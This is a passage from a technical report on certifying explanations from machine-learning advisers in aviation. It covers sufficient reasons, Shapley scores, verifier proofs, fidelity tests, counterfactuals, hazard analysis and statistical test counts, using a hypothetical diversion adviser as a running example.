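| The cited facts match their source | Each displayed value agrees with the source record, within a stated tolerance and age | The screen shows "wet" and the current runway report says "dry" |
| The cited factors determined the output | Each belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output | The advice never depends on the state of the runway |
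| The cited factors suffice for the output | Every admissible case that shares them gets the same output | One case with a wet runway and the same crosswind in which the system recommends continuing |
| The stated change would alter the output | The output changes when engineers make that change and rerun the same version of the model | The system still recommends diverting on a dry runway |
| The confidence figure matches observed accuracy | Among cases that display a given figure, the share of correct outputs equals it within a stated margin | Advice displayed at 90% is correct 70% of the time |
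| Similar cases get similar reasons | Cases that differ by less than the measurement error, and get the same output, also get the same reason unless the model's behaviour differs between them | One more knot of wind switches the displayed reason from runway to fuel, and nothing in the model accounts for it |

EASA's objective EXP-17 calls for valid explanations but does not define "valid". An applicant could define it by declaring which of these claims a display contains. The adviser that acts on the time of day but displays the weather passes the check that existing display rules already provide for, because its cited facts match their source. It fails on sufficiency, because it may recommend continuing on a wet and windy morning. It also fails the claim about a stated change, which an engineer can show with one rerun.

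The claims need very different amounts of evidence. Sufficiency covers every admissible case, so testing can refute it, but only a proof or an exhaustive check can establish it. The next flight could disagree with the explanation even after ten thousand have agreed with it.

To verify a confidence figure, engineers have to count how many of the recommendations displayed with it were correct. Among 1,000 recommendations displayed at 90%, chance alone could move the observed share of correct ones by about two percentage points either way, and among 100 by about six. Engineers also need a definition of "correct", which is difficult for diversions because Zhang and colleagues found that most of them have no inherently right answer. A figure that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in particular conditions, such as thunderstorms.

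Consistency is the easiest criterion to meet dishonestly, because a display that gives the weather as the reason for every recommendation is perfectly consistent. A faithful explanation of an erratic model will also be erratic, and smoothing it out would hide a defect. Consistency is therefore worth checking only alongside the criteria about the factors.

The six claims make it possible to say that an explanation is wrong, but they do not cover whether diverting is good advice. Even if all six are true, only experiments with operators can show whether pilots understand them and use them to catch mistakes.

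### What "sufficient" means

Researchers have given the sufficiency claim an exact definition. Let f be the model, x the case in hand and A the set of admissible cases. A set of inputs S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if:

for every z in A, if z agrees with x on all the inputs in S, then f(z) = f(x)

The full set of inputs always meets this definition but explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards. A set is subset-minimal if removing any member breaks the guarantee, and cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer members.

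Suppose the whole diversion adviser consisted of one rule, with inputs that are either 1 (true) or 0 (false):

divert if (wet and crosswind) or closed

On this flight wet = 1, crosswind = 1 and closed = 0, so the rule recommends diverting. When wet and crosswind are both 1, the rule recommends diverting whether closed is 0 or 1, so {wet, crosswind} is a sufficient reason. When wet is 1 but crosswind and closed are both 0, the rule recommends continuing, so {wet} is not sufficient.

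"Because the runway is wet" is still true in the weaker sense that a dry runway would have reversed the advice if the other two inputs had stayed the same. But a pilot who used it to predict the system's behaviour would be wrong on the next wet, calm day. A display can reasonably show a partial reason, and often must, because full reasons may be long. It should then say "partly because", and the developer should test the reason as a contributing factor.

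Suppose the airport is also closed, so that all three inputs are 1. There are now two minimal sufficient reasons, {closed} and {wet, crosswind}. An engineer who changed the inputs one at a time would find that the rule still recommends diverting each time, and might conclude that none of them mattered. The table's criterion for "determined" therefore refers to membership of a minimal set. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) uses the same test of whether an input is relevant. The case also complicates consistency, because a search program can pick {closed} on one flight and {wet, crosswind} on an identical one and be right both times. Refaeli and colleagues note that the set found by the usual search depends strongly on the order in which the program tries to remove inputs.

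Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which cases count as admissible. If strong crosswinds at this airport occurred only with rain, no admissible case would combine crosswind = 1 with wet = 0, and {crosswind} alone would be sufficient. The set of admissible cases, A, is therefore a safety requirement that somebody has to validate. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside A. In their 2021 survey, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues at Airbus and the University of Toulouse draw on NIST's principles to argue, similarly, that a system should give no explanation for an input outside the scope of its algorithm. The tablet should therefore show no reason when the warning is on.

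### Shapley scores answer a different question

Many explanation displays rank inputs by a numerical score. The most popular scores are Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The SHAP software applies the idea to a model's inputs.

The calculation uses a value v(S) for each set of inputs S. This value is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others vary. For inputs that are 0 or 1, *Shapley Revisited* (2025) defines v(S) as the unweighted average over all possible combinations of values for the other inputs. This treats the inputs as independent, with 0 and 1 equally likely. For the diversion rule, v(S) is the share of those combinations in which the rule recommends diverting.

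| Inputs held at their actual values | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| wet = 1 | 3/4 |
| crosswind = 1 | 3/4 |
| closed = 0 | 1/4 |
| wet = 1, crosswind = 1 | 1 |
| wet = 1, closed = 0 | 1/2 |
| crosswind = 1, closed = 0 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 |

An input's Shapley score is the average amount by which v rises when that input joins the set, taken over every order in which the inputs could join. With n inputs:

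φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every S that does not contain i

Three inputs can be added in six orders. In two of them, wet comes first and raises v from 5/8 to 3/4, a gain of 1/8. In two more, it comes second and raises v by 1/4, from 3/4 to 1 after crosswind and from 1/4 to 1/2 after closed. In the last two, it comes third and raises v by 1/2.

φ(wet) = (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2) ÷ 6 = 7/24

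Crosswind plays the same part in the rule, so it also scores 7/24. Closed = 0 lowers v by 3/8 when it comes first, lowers it by 1/4 when it comes second, and changes nothing when it comes third.

φ(closed) = (−3/8 − 3/8 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = −5/24

The three scores add up to 9/24, or 3/8, which is the difference between this output (1) and the average output (5/8). They measure how far each known fact moved the expected advice away from that average. The sufficient reason shows which facts guarantee the advice. The input "closed" is in no minimal sufficient reason here, and changing it would not alter the advice, yet its score is five-sevenths the size of the score for "wet". A pilot who saw three bars of similar length could easily conclude that the airport's status helped determine the advice.

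The scores also depend on how common each input value is. Airports rarely close, and if the chance of closure is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2, the score for "closed" shrinks to about −0.004 and the other two rise to about 0.37. The sufficient reason stays the same because it depends on which cases can occur, not how often they do.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes worse examples, in which the only relevant input scores 0 while irrelevant ones do not. *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends giving up existing SHAP scores where rigour is paramount, and proposes a new version tied to sufficient reasons. The criticism assumes that importance means belonging to a sufficient reason, which defenders of the scores needn't accept. The −5/24 is a good answer to whether an open airport counts for or against diverting, which a developer studying a model may well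 want to know, but it is a mistake to present the number as the reason for the advice.

The software may also calculate the scores incorrectly. In an experiment on a small type of neural network, *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) found that on average 47% of the inputs that SHAP identified as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they could not have affected the output. An exact calculation of the kind above would give these inputs a score of 0, so the errors probably come from estimating the scores by sampling.

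Exact calculation requires a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with every additional input. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) reduce the work with techniques from neural network verification, which put guaranteed limits on many sets at once. They calculated exact scores for a network with 2²⁵ sets of inputs (about 33 million) in roughly five minutes, whereas the standard exact program ran out of memory above about a million sets. For a network with 2⁶⁰ sets, they obtained limits within 10% of the output in 13 seconds, although the method failed on three smaller problems. An engineer can now verify a claim such as "the score for wet is between 0.28 and 0.30" for networks of this size, though it is still a claim about averages.

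### Proving a reason with a verifier

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given region. To check whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason for an output, it holds those inputs fixed, lets the others vary, and tries to prove that the output stays the same.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a toy network with three inputs, set to 0, 1 and 1. The second and third inputs stay fixed at 1 while the first ranges from 0 to 1. One neuron in the next layer multiplies the three inputs by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its value lies between 3 and 5. The verifier carries such ranges forward through the network until it has a range for each class's score, which is 15 to 22 for the first class and 46 to 55 for the second. The second range is entirely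 above the first, so the network will choose the second class for any first input from 0 to 1, and the other two inputs are a sufficient reason for that choice.

If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges include values the network cannot produce. The verifier then has to split the problem into smaller pieces and try again, and this splitting accounts for most of the computation.

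To find a minimal reason, a search program starts with all the inputs and tries to remove them one by one, calling the verifier once for each input. For the diversion rule, it can drop "closed". When it tries to drop "wet", the verifier returns a counterexample (dry, strong crosswind, airport open), so "wet" stays. "Crosswind" stays because dropping it also produces a counterexample. Finding the smallest of all sufficient reasons is much harder, and for general networks the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

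An Oxford thesis, *On the role of explainability and uncertainty in ensuring safety* (2022), used existing verifiers to extract sufficient reasons and to repair explanations from Anchors, a popular tool that looks for sufficient sets by sampling. Anchors' explanations often need such repair. Bassan and colleagues checked the explanations that Anchors and a similar tool, SIS, gave for 100 images from each of three collections. Anchors took about a second per image. At most 25% of the explanations were sufficient for any pairing of tool and collection, and for one pairing none were.

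Three later projects try to reduce the computation in different ways. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuse work from one call to the next. In *FAME* (2026), Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, some of them at Airbus, discard many inputs at once instead of one at a time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a simpler kind of network that passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results, so a verifier can examine each part separately. Refaeli and colleagues extend this to networks in which some inputs interact.

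| Project | Networks | Mean time per explanation | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | Classifiers of digits, objects and traffic signs | 2 minutes to 2.8 hours | Sufficient and subset-minimal |
| De Palma and colleagues | Image classifiers with up to 17.2 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.8 hours for the largest | Sufficient, with many pixels undecided |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Classifiers of digits and traffic signs | 5 to 9 seconds | Sufficient, not always minimal |
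| Bassan and colleagues, 2026 | Additive networks on three tables of medical or credit data | 36 seconds to 5 minutes | Sufficient and as small as possible |
| Refaeli and colleagues | Additive networks with limited interactions on nine tables of data | 40 seconds to 14 minutes | Sufficient and as small as possible |

The times come from different machines, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable. A diversion adviser with a few dozen numerical inputs looks most like the networks in the last two rows, so proofs for it seem feasible. Image classifiers are at the limit of what is feasible. Language models, which might phrase a reason fluently, have billions of parameters and are far beyond that limit.

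If the verifier runs out of time, an explanation can still be valid but give the operator very little information. De Palma and colleagues gave the verifier 60 seconds for each call on their largest network. Under the standard definition of a reason, the explanation of a handwritten digit contained 452 of the image's 784 pixels on average. The verifier had not shown that any of them mattered; they were all included because it ran out of time. Such an explanation meets the sufficiency criterion, but it is unknown whether it meets the criterion for "determined". De Palma and colleagues propose sorting inputs into three groups: those proved not to matter, those with a counterexample showing that they do, and those the verifier could not settle. On the same images, this gave 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 unsettled ones. An assurance file should also list these groups separately.

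A more serious limitation is that most of these proofs let the other inputs move only a short distance from their actual values, because a wider range is harder to verify. For the tablet, the proof might cover a wind change of a knot or two but not a dry runway. If the model's output stays the same throughout such a small range, no input needs to be fixed, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. In one of Refaeli and colleagues' medical tests, the average reason contained 1.6% of the inputs. That dataset normally has 30 inputs, so the average is about half an input, and many of the reasons must have been empty. Boumazouza and colleagues averaged their results only over images for which the output could change. An empty reason shows that no small change would have mattered, which is reassuring about the model's stability but doesn't explain to a pilot why the system recommended diverting.

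Some explanations can be proved before the flight. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved general statements about small neural networks built for a version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One statement put a limit on a network's score for "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The maker of a diversion adviser could similarly try to prove, over the whole operating domain, that the system always recommends diverting if the runway is wet and the crosswind exceeds 30 knots. The display could then show that statement whenever it applied, with no calculation in the air. The developer would need to prove each statement separately and would find that some were false, which would be useful to know.

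### Measuring fidelity and scrambling the model

Most explanation tools offer no proof, so developers measure an explanation's fidelity, meaning how well it fits the model. One way is to build a simple model that imitates the complex one, use it as the explanation, and report how often the two give the same output, for example in 97% of test cases. Developers can also remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, usually by setting them to a neutral value, and measure how much the output changes.

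An explanation can be right on average and still fail in the cases that matter most. If calm evenings make up 3% of flights, an explanation that always names the weather could agree with the time-of-day adviser on the other 97%, but all its errors would fall on the flights where the crew most needed to know that something was wrong. The additive networks are a real example. Bassan and colleagues replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds. On two sets of credit data, only 31% and 25% of the resulting explanations were sufficient. The sampled explanations were also shorter than the proved ones, averaging about three inputs instead of four to six, so a reader would probably have preferred them.

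Removing inputs causes a different problem, because it creates cases unlike those in the model's training data. A crosswind of zero with gusts of 40 knots is not a real weather report, so the model's response to it reveals little about real flights. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the pixels that each explanation method ranked as most important and then retraining the image classifiers. Several popular methods did no better than a random ranking. A year later, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit the same weakness. They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but not on the artificial ones that SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, generate for their tests. The explanations often named harmless inputs instead of race. A fidelity score is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluator, rather than the applicant's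 tool, chooses the test cases.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed a simpler check for saliency maps, the highlighted images on EASA's list of techniques. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, to see whether the map changed. If a map looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it cannot be showing what the network learned. In another test they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. Some methods passed, including plain gradients. Guided backpropagation, which produced some of the sharpest pictures, failed, and its maps resembled the output of a program that only finds edges.

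In 2020 Leon Sixt and colleagues confirmed the finding for several other popular methods, which largely ignored the later layers of the network, and gave a mathematical reason for it. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues exposed weaknesses in the test. They showed that scrambling from the last layer backwards leaves much of the signal in the network intact, and that the usual way of comparing maps favours noisy ones. The test can expose an explanation that has nothing to do with the model, but it is a poor way to rank the explanations that pass.

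A test that randomizes the model's weights would suit a text display well. An engineer could load random weights into the diversion adviser and read the reasons it gives for its now meaningless recommendations. If the screen still shows "wet runway, strong crosswind" whenever the weather is bad, a separate routine is describing the weather rather than the model. The engineer could also add an input known not to affect the network's output, such as the gate number, and fail any explanation that names it. Both tests take little effort, and the time-of-day adviser would fail the first.

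### What would have changed the advice

"The system would have recommended continuing if the runway had been dry" is a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that people affected by automated decisions should receive such explanations, partly because producing them doesn't require examining the model's internal workings. They are also the easiest kind to check, by rerunning the model with the stated change. When a verifier searches for a sufficient reason, the counterexamples it returns are already counterfactuals, so one search can supply both kinds of explanation.

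The wording of an explanation determines how much there is to check. "At 15 knots the system would have recommended continuing" can be checked with one rerun. "Below 20 knots the system would have recommended continuing" covers every wind speed below 20, so it would be false if the system did not recommend continuing at 12 knots. The changed case must also be possible. If the engineer sets the runway to dry but leaves heavy rain in the weather report, the rerun correctly calculates the result for a situation that cannot occur.

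The same advice may have many counterfactuals, each true on its own. In the example, either a dry runway or a light crosswind would have reversed the advice, so a display that mentions only the runway leaves the crew unaware of the effect of the wind. Programs usually choose the smallest change, but "smallest" depends on how the developer weighs a knot of wind against a millimetre of water. Slack and colleagues also showed in 2021 that developers could train models so that slightly altering the starting case led the search to a very different counterfactual. Rerunning the model would confirm each counterfactual, but together they would give a misleading picture of the model. An applicant that relies on counterfactuals should therefore have to declare the rule for choosing them and test it for consistency.

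### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read. In her view, a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model completely would be the model itself. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. She also rejects the idea that readable models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, named inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending that can use more than 100 items. A short rule list using only age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate.

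The diversion rule in this section is the kind of model Rudin recommends. Anyone can read its sufficient reasons directly, and if the display shows the part of the rule that applied, the explanation needs no separate proof of faithfulness.

Her claim that every separate explanation must be wrong somewhere is too strong. It holds for an explanation meant to imitate the whole model, but a sufficient reason covers only the cases that share certain inputs. It can be exactly right about all of those cases without reproducing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

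A model built from simple parts can still be hard to read. Zachary Lipton noted in 2016 that a long rule list or a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The weighted sum in Zhang and colleagues' diversion prototype was hard to follow for the same reason. The sampling experiment shows that people can also misread additive networks, which are considered easy to interpret because a developer can plot the effect of each input as a curve. People who rely on plotted points can miss a narrow dip between them and draw the wrong conclusion. A readable model therefore still needs verification, but it is far easier to verify. Boumazouza and colleagues note that sufficient reasons are tractable for some simpler kinds of classifier but hard to compute for random forests and neural networks.

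The evidence on accuracy is mixed. On bicycle-hire data, Refaeli and colleagues raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% by allowing up to four inputs to interact instead of two, but the proofs became substantially harder to complete. The gain is small, but this is the kind of trade-off that Rudin doubts. Images are more difficult for her position because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could refer to. For images, her group built a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples and displays the matches. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that ordinary JPEG compression could sharply change the network's similarity score for two patches, even when people saw no difference.

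Rudin's argument is strongest for systems like the diversion adviser, which have a few dozen named inputs and whose users have to judge the advice. A regulator could ask the applicant to build the best readable model it can and report how much less accurate that model is than the opaque one. If the difference is a fraction of a percentage point, the applicant would have to justify months of verification work to explain an opaque model it did not need.

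## Can hazard analysis, traceability and testing be extended to explanations?

A manufacturer that keeps an opaque diversion adviser instead of replacing it with a readable model has to demonstrate that the adviser's explanations are safe enough to show a crew. Engineers can extend most of the usual assurance process to explanations, but traceability is the weak point because nobody designed any part of a learned model to represent a reason.

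Bloomfield and Rushby divide the development of critical systems into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards and write safety requirements to control them. They then check that the requirements cover the hazards, specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and set out the whole argument in an assurance case. They repeat the steps as needed, because a safety measure can create new hazards. If they add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay, for example, they have to consider what happens if it fails. An explanation that helps a crew catch bad advice is also a safety measure, so the hazard analysis should cover its failures.

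### Six ways for an explanation to fail

The table shows a hazard analysis of the explanation on the tablet. The severities are illustrative first estimates on the FAA's scale, for an aircraft with little fuel to spare. An analyst would revise them with pilots.

| Failure | Effect on the crew | Severity | Could the crew notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: the space for the reason is blank | They judge the advice from the weather report and charts, which takes longer | Minor | Yes, at once |
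| Late: the reason appears after they have begun to act | They decide without it, or read it when they should be flying the approach | Minor to major | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| False fact: the screen shows "dry" and the runway is wet | They continue to a runway they would have avoided | Hazardous | Sometimes, by asking the tower |
| True fact that was not the reason: the screen shows the weather, but the time of day determined the advice | They trust the adviser in situations where it is unreliable | Major to hazardous | Hardly ever, because everything they can check is correct |
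| Omitted decisive factor: the screen shows the runway, but the location of the airline's ground staff tipped the balance | They cannot weigh that factor against fuel or a sick passenger | Major | Only if they think of it themselves |
| Right reason for wrong advice: the weather is bad and the model acted on it, but the alternate is full | They divert to an airport that cannot take them | Major to hazardous | Possibly, from their own knowledge of the traffic |

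As with attitude displays, the failures that a crew can see are mostly the milder ones. The hardest failure to notice is an explanation citing a true fact that was not the reason for the advice. It is also hard to analyse, because it may do no harm on the flight where it occurs. If the advice is right, the crew land safely and trust the adviser a little more. The harm comes weeks later, when they accept bad advice with an equally plausible reason. Safety analysts see the same pattern in latent failures, such as a broken backup pump that nobody notices until the main pump stops. They limit the risk by having mechanics test the backup at intervals. An airline could test explanations in a similar way by rerunning the adviser on a sample of recorded flights each month, with the stated factors changed, to check whether the advice changes.

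The full alternate differs from the other cases because the explanation is accurate. The explanation still fails in its intended function of helping the crew judge the advice, but an analyst who looked only for false explanations would leave this case out of the table.

### One requirement for each failure

Each failure leads to a requirement, and each requirement should trace to something in the design and to evidence. The figures here are examples.

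| Failure | Requirement | Design element | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Every recommendation appears with a reason or with the notice "No reason available" | Display software | Tests in which engineers disable the explanation generator |
| Late | The reason appears within one second of the recommendation and fits on two lines | Timing budget and screen layout | Worst-case timing measurements and simulator trials |
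| False fact | Each value matches its source and is within the age limit for its type | Data interface and staleness check | Tests with corrupted and outdated reports |
| True fact that was not the reason | Each factor shown helped to determine the recommendation | None in the model | Reruns or proofs on the finished model |
| Omitted decisive factor | The factors shown guarantee the recommendation, or the display says "partly because" | None in the model | Reruns can refute it, and only a proof or exhaustive check can establish it |
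| Right reason for wrong advice | The display names relevant matters that the adviser ignores | List of inputs, but none in the model for inputs it weighs badly | Comparison with a task analysis, and simulator trials with wrong advice |

The two-line limit is meant to keep reading time short. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) warns that too much detail could delay operators' decisions at a critical moment, even in normal situations. A test of how quickly the text appears would not reveal this delay, because a pilot could still take twenty seconds to read text that appears within a second.

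For the full alternate, the display could show "Traffic at alternates not considered". That notice would have been useful when Hamburg closed and Hanover filled up. Pilots can easily start to ignore a notice that never changes, so designers might show it only when a nearby airport closes. Such a notice works only for factors that the adviser leaves out entirely. If the adviser receives traffic data but gives them too little weight, nobody can write the notice in advance.

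*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses "soundness" to mean that an explanation is the actual reason behind a decision. Its definition also says that the decision will change if the conditions behind the explanation turn out to be false. That condition is too strict as a requirement. For example, if the weather was bad and the airport was also closed, an engineer who applied it literally would reject the weather as a reason for diverting, because the adviser would have recommended diverting anyway.

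### Where the trace stops

An auditor can trace the requirements that an explanation be present, on time and factually correct to a piece of code and then to a test result. The requirement that each factor in the explanation helped determine the recommendation can be traced only as far as the model, because the model is a long list of numbers in which no line or module corresponds to a factor such as "wet runway".

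Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined which objectives of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, a neural network could meet. They assume that nobody can in practice map a network's weights to specific functions, and they conclude that such a model cannot meet the traceability objectives. They also reject treating the weights as a configuration file to get around this problem, because the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which they consider impossible for a large model. To show how little code coverage reveals, they cite earlier work in which one randomly chosen input exercised all of a network's code.

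They solve this by staying at level D, where the worst failure condition is minor. They treat the trained network as a detailed software requirement, and DO-178C has no objectives for detailed requirements at that level. This approach is legitimate for modest functions. It would suit an explanation only if a false reason had minor effects at worst, and several rows of the hazard table suggest the effects could be more serious.

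*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the same gap, but attributes it partly to networks that do not give repeatable outputs. That claim is too strong for a diversion adviser with fixed weights, because engineers can give it the same flight twice and get the same advice. When a test fails, they can repeat it exactly and still not know which part of the model to inspect.

Engineers can instead trace the reason given in an explanation to the training data, the training process and test results. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean recommended verifying the data, the learning process and the trained model separately, with data that developers can trace to its origins. An auditor could trace "wet runway" to the training flights that had one, then to the record of the training run, then to tests in which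 only the state of the runway changes. This would show that the model could have learned the relation between a wet runway and its advice, and that it behaves as if it had. A regulator would have to decide whether this evidence is an acceptable substitute for a design.

Another repair is to make the explanation generator test each reason before showing it. Before it displays "wet runway", the generator reruns the adviser with the runway set to dry and checks whether the advice changes. Programmers write this routine by hand, so the requirement can be traced to code even though the adviser remains opaque. If the airport were also closed, however, the advice would stay the same on a dry runway, and the routine would wrongly leave out the weather. Searching for a set of inputs that guarantees the advice, whatever the other inputs are, would avoid that mistake, but such proofs take too long for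 the one-second limit.

Engineers should check that an explanation method produces the right kind of evidence before they measure its accuracy. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) applies this check to methods for self-driving cars. It derives 19 criteria from road-vehicle safety standards and guidance, and scores six classes of explanation method against them. Where the criteria call for a chain of causes and effects, a ranked list of features fails however accurate it is, because a list has no links between its items. Only structural causal models, which are diagrams of what affects what with estimates attached, failed none of the criteria. This result depends on a strict reading of the word "causal" in the standards, and the paper accepts that other methods would do better under other readings.

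Priyadershi and colleagues also tried three of the methods on 1,996 real driving clips with added disturbances such as fog and darkness. SHAP's five top-ranked features included the actual disturbance in 53% of the failures they examined. The causal model produced the right kind of diagram, but only three of the seven disturbances ever appeared in it with a path to the car's trajectory. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found that all seven had an effect. As they stress, an explanation in an acceptable form can therefore still be wrong, so the requirement still needs tests of the explanation's content.

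### An assurance level for the reason

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how the severity of a function's failure determines its assurance level. An explanation that has its own failure conditions therefore needs its own level. If the analysts confirm that giving the operator a false reason could be hazardous, that level is B.

The explanation could need a higher assurance level than the advice. If the manufacturer takes safety credit for the crew's check, the adviser's level falls, but the check relies on the explanation, so the severity shifts from the adviser to the explanation. A manufacturer that takes no such credit has to build the adviser to the full level, but can give the explanation a lower level if it shows that a wrong reason won't make bad advice more persuasive.

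An explanation generator written as conventional software could meet level B, which regulators do not yet allow for a learned one. But even a well-written generator can fail together with the adviser if they share a model or inputs. When one network produces both the recommendation and the reason, a flaw from training can affect both. Using separate programs only partly solves this, because both may read the same weather report. If that report is outdated, the adviser may recommend diverting and the generator may display "wet runway", so the explanation matches the recommendation even though both are wrong.

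Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the adviser is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, and the explanation conceals the error once in 100. If the two failures are independent, the crew receive bad advice with a convincing reason once in 100,000 recommendations:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Now suppose that outdated reports cause half of the adviser's errors and always falsify the reason as well. The rate becomes:

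1/1,000 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) ≈ 1/2,000

That is about fifty times worse, although the adviser is no less accurate. Both calculations also assume that the crew reject every recommendation whose reason looks wrong.

A faithful explanation has to depend on the adviser, because it is meant to show what the adviser did, including its mistakes. Complete independence would therefore not solve the problem, since a second model, trained by another team on other data, would give its own reasons for diverting rather than the adviser's. Designers can still separate some of the parts. For example, the generator can query the adviser while the display takes the state of the runway from a different source and alerts the crew if the two disagree.

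Bloomfield and Rushby discuss two ways to compensate for a component that engineers cannot fully understand. One is to develop a second component separately and have the system compare the two sets of results. This almost certainly improves reliability, but the gain is hard to measure, and engineers can't simply assume that the two components fail independently. The other is to add a guard, a simpler and more thoroughly assured program that checks the output while the system is running. A guard works well when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, choosing the best alternate airport is hard, but a few hand-written rules can check that its runway is long enough, its weather is within limits and the aircraft has the fuel to reach it. Such a guard would catch some bad advice without relying on an explanation or on the crew's attention.

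### How many trials, and who marks them

Suppose testers examine n explanations and find nothing wrong. If a fraction p of all explanations is bad, the chance of n good ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, they set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials with no bad explanations, testers can be 95% confident that no more than about 1 explanation in 1,000 is bad. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

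| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Work for one expert at three minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 15,000 hours, or about nine working years |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 1.5 million hours, or about 900 working years |

A single bad explanation among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630.

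Aviation targets are set per flight hour, which helps the applicant when explanations are shown rarely. If a crew receives a diversion recommendation only once in 1,000 flight hours, a limit of one bad explanation per 100,000 flight hours allows 1 in 100 explanations to be bad. About 300 trials with no bad explanations would support that. A limit of one per 10 million flight hours would require about 30,000 such trials.

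Much of this advantage disappears if the explanation's purpose is to expose bad advice, because only trials with bad advice then count. If the adviser is wrong once in 1,000 cases, testers would need about 300,000 ordinary cases to collect 300 with bad advice. They could induce bad advice by feeding in outdated reports or simulating airport closures, but the rule of three would then apply only to the kinds of error they had thought of, which may not resemble those that occur in service.

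The trials also have to be independent and representative. Three thousand cases from thirty storms contain much less information than 3,000 separate flights, and running the same case again adds none. If the developers retrain the model, they have to restart the count unless they can show that the earlier results still apply. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines how to use prior knowledge when no failures have occurred. An applicant with a proof covering part of the operating domain might use such a method to ask for fewer trials, but would first have to agree with the regulator on how much weight to give the proof.

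Testers of conventional software can run fewer tests because they assume that one test can represent a whole class of similar inputs. If a hand-written rule handles a crosswind of 31 knots correctly, it will probably handle 32. An expert interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that certifiers rely on this "uniformity hypothesis". They also assume that a competent programmer doesn't make completely unpredictable errors. Neither assumption is safe for a learned model, because testers struggle to say which inputs are similar and nobody programmed the decision.

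The formula's reliability depends on how well the person or program marking each trial recognises bad explanations. If the markers miss half of them, the testers need twice as many trials, and if the markers cannot recognise a certain kind of failure at all, no number of trials is enough. For example, a panel of pilots could approve 30 million explanations from the adviser that acts on the time of day but cites bad weather, because bad weather is a sensible reason to divert.

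A computer can compare displayed facts with their sources, and it can change the stated factors and rerun the adviser. At a hundredth of a second per rerun, 30 million reruns would take about three and a half days. Pilots are still better judges of whether an explanation omits something important or supports poor advice. They will disagree about some cases, so the test plan has to specify in advance how many must object for an explanation to fail. The tool that generated the explanations shouldn't grade them, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

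### A safety argument for a ventilator adviser

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) is one of the most detailed attempts to use explanations in a safety argument. It examines a neural network that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long risks complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was therefore that the prediction should be timely.

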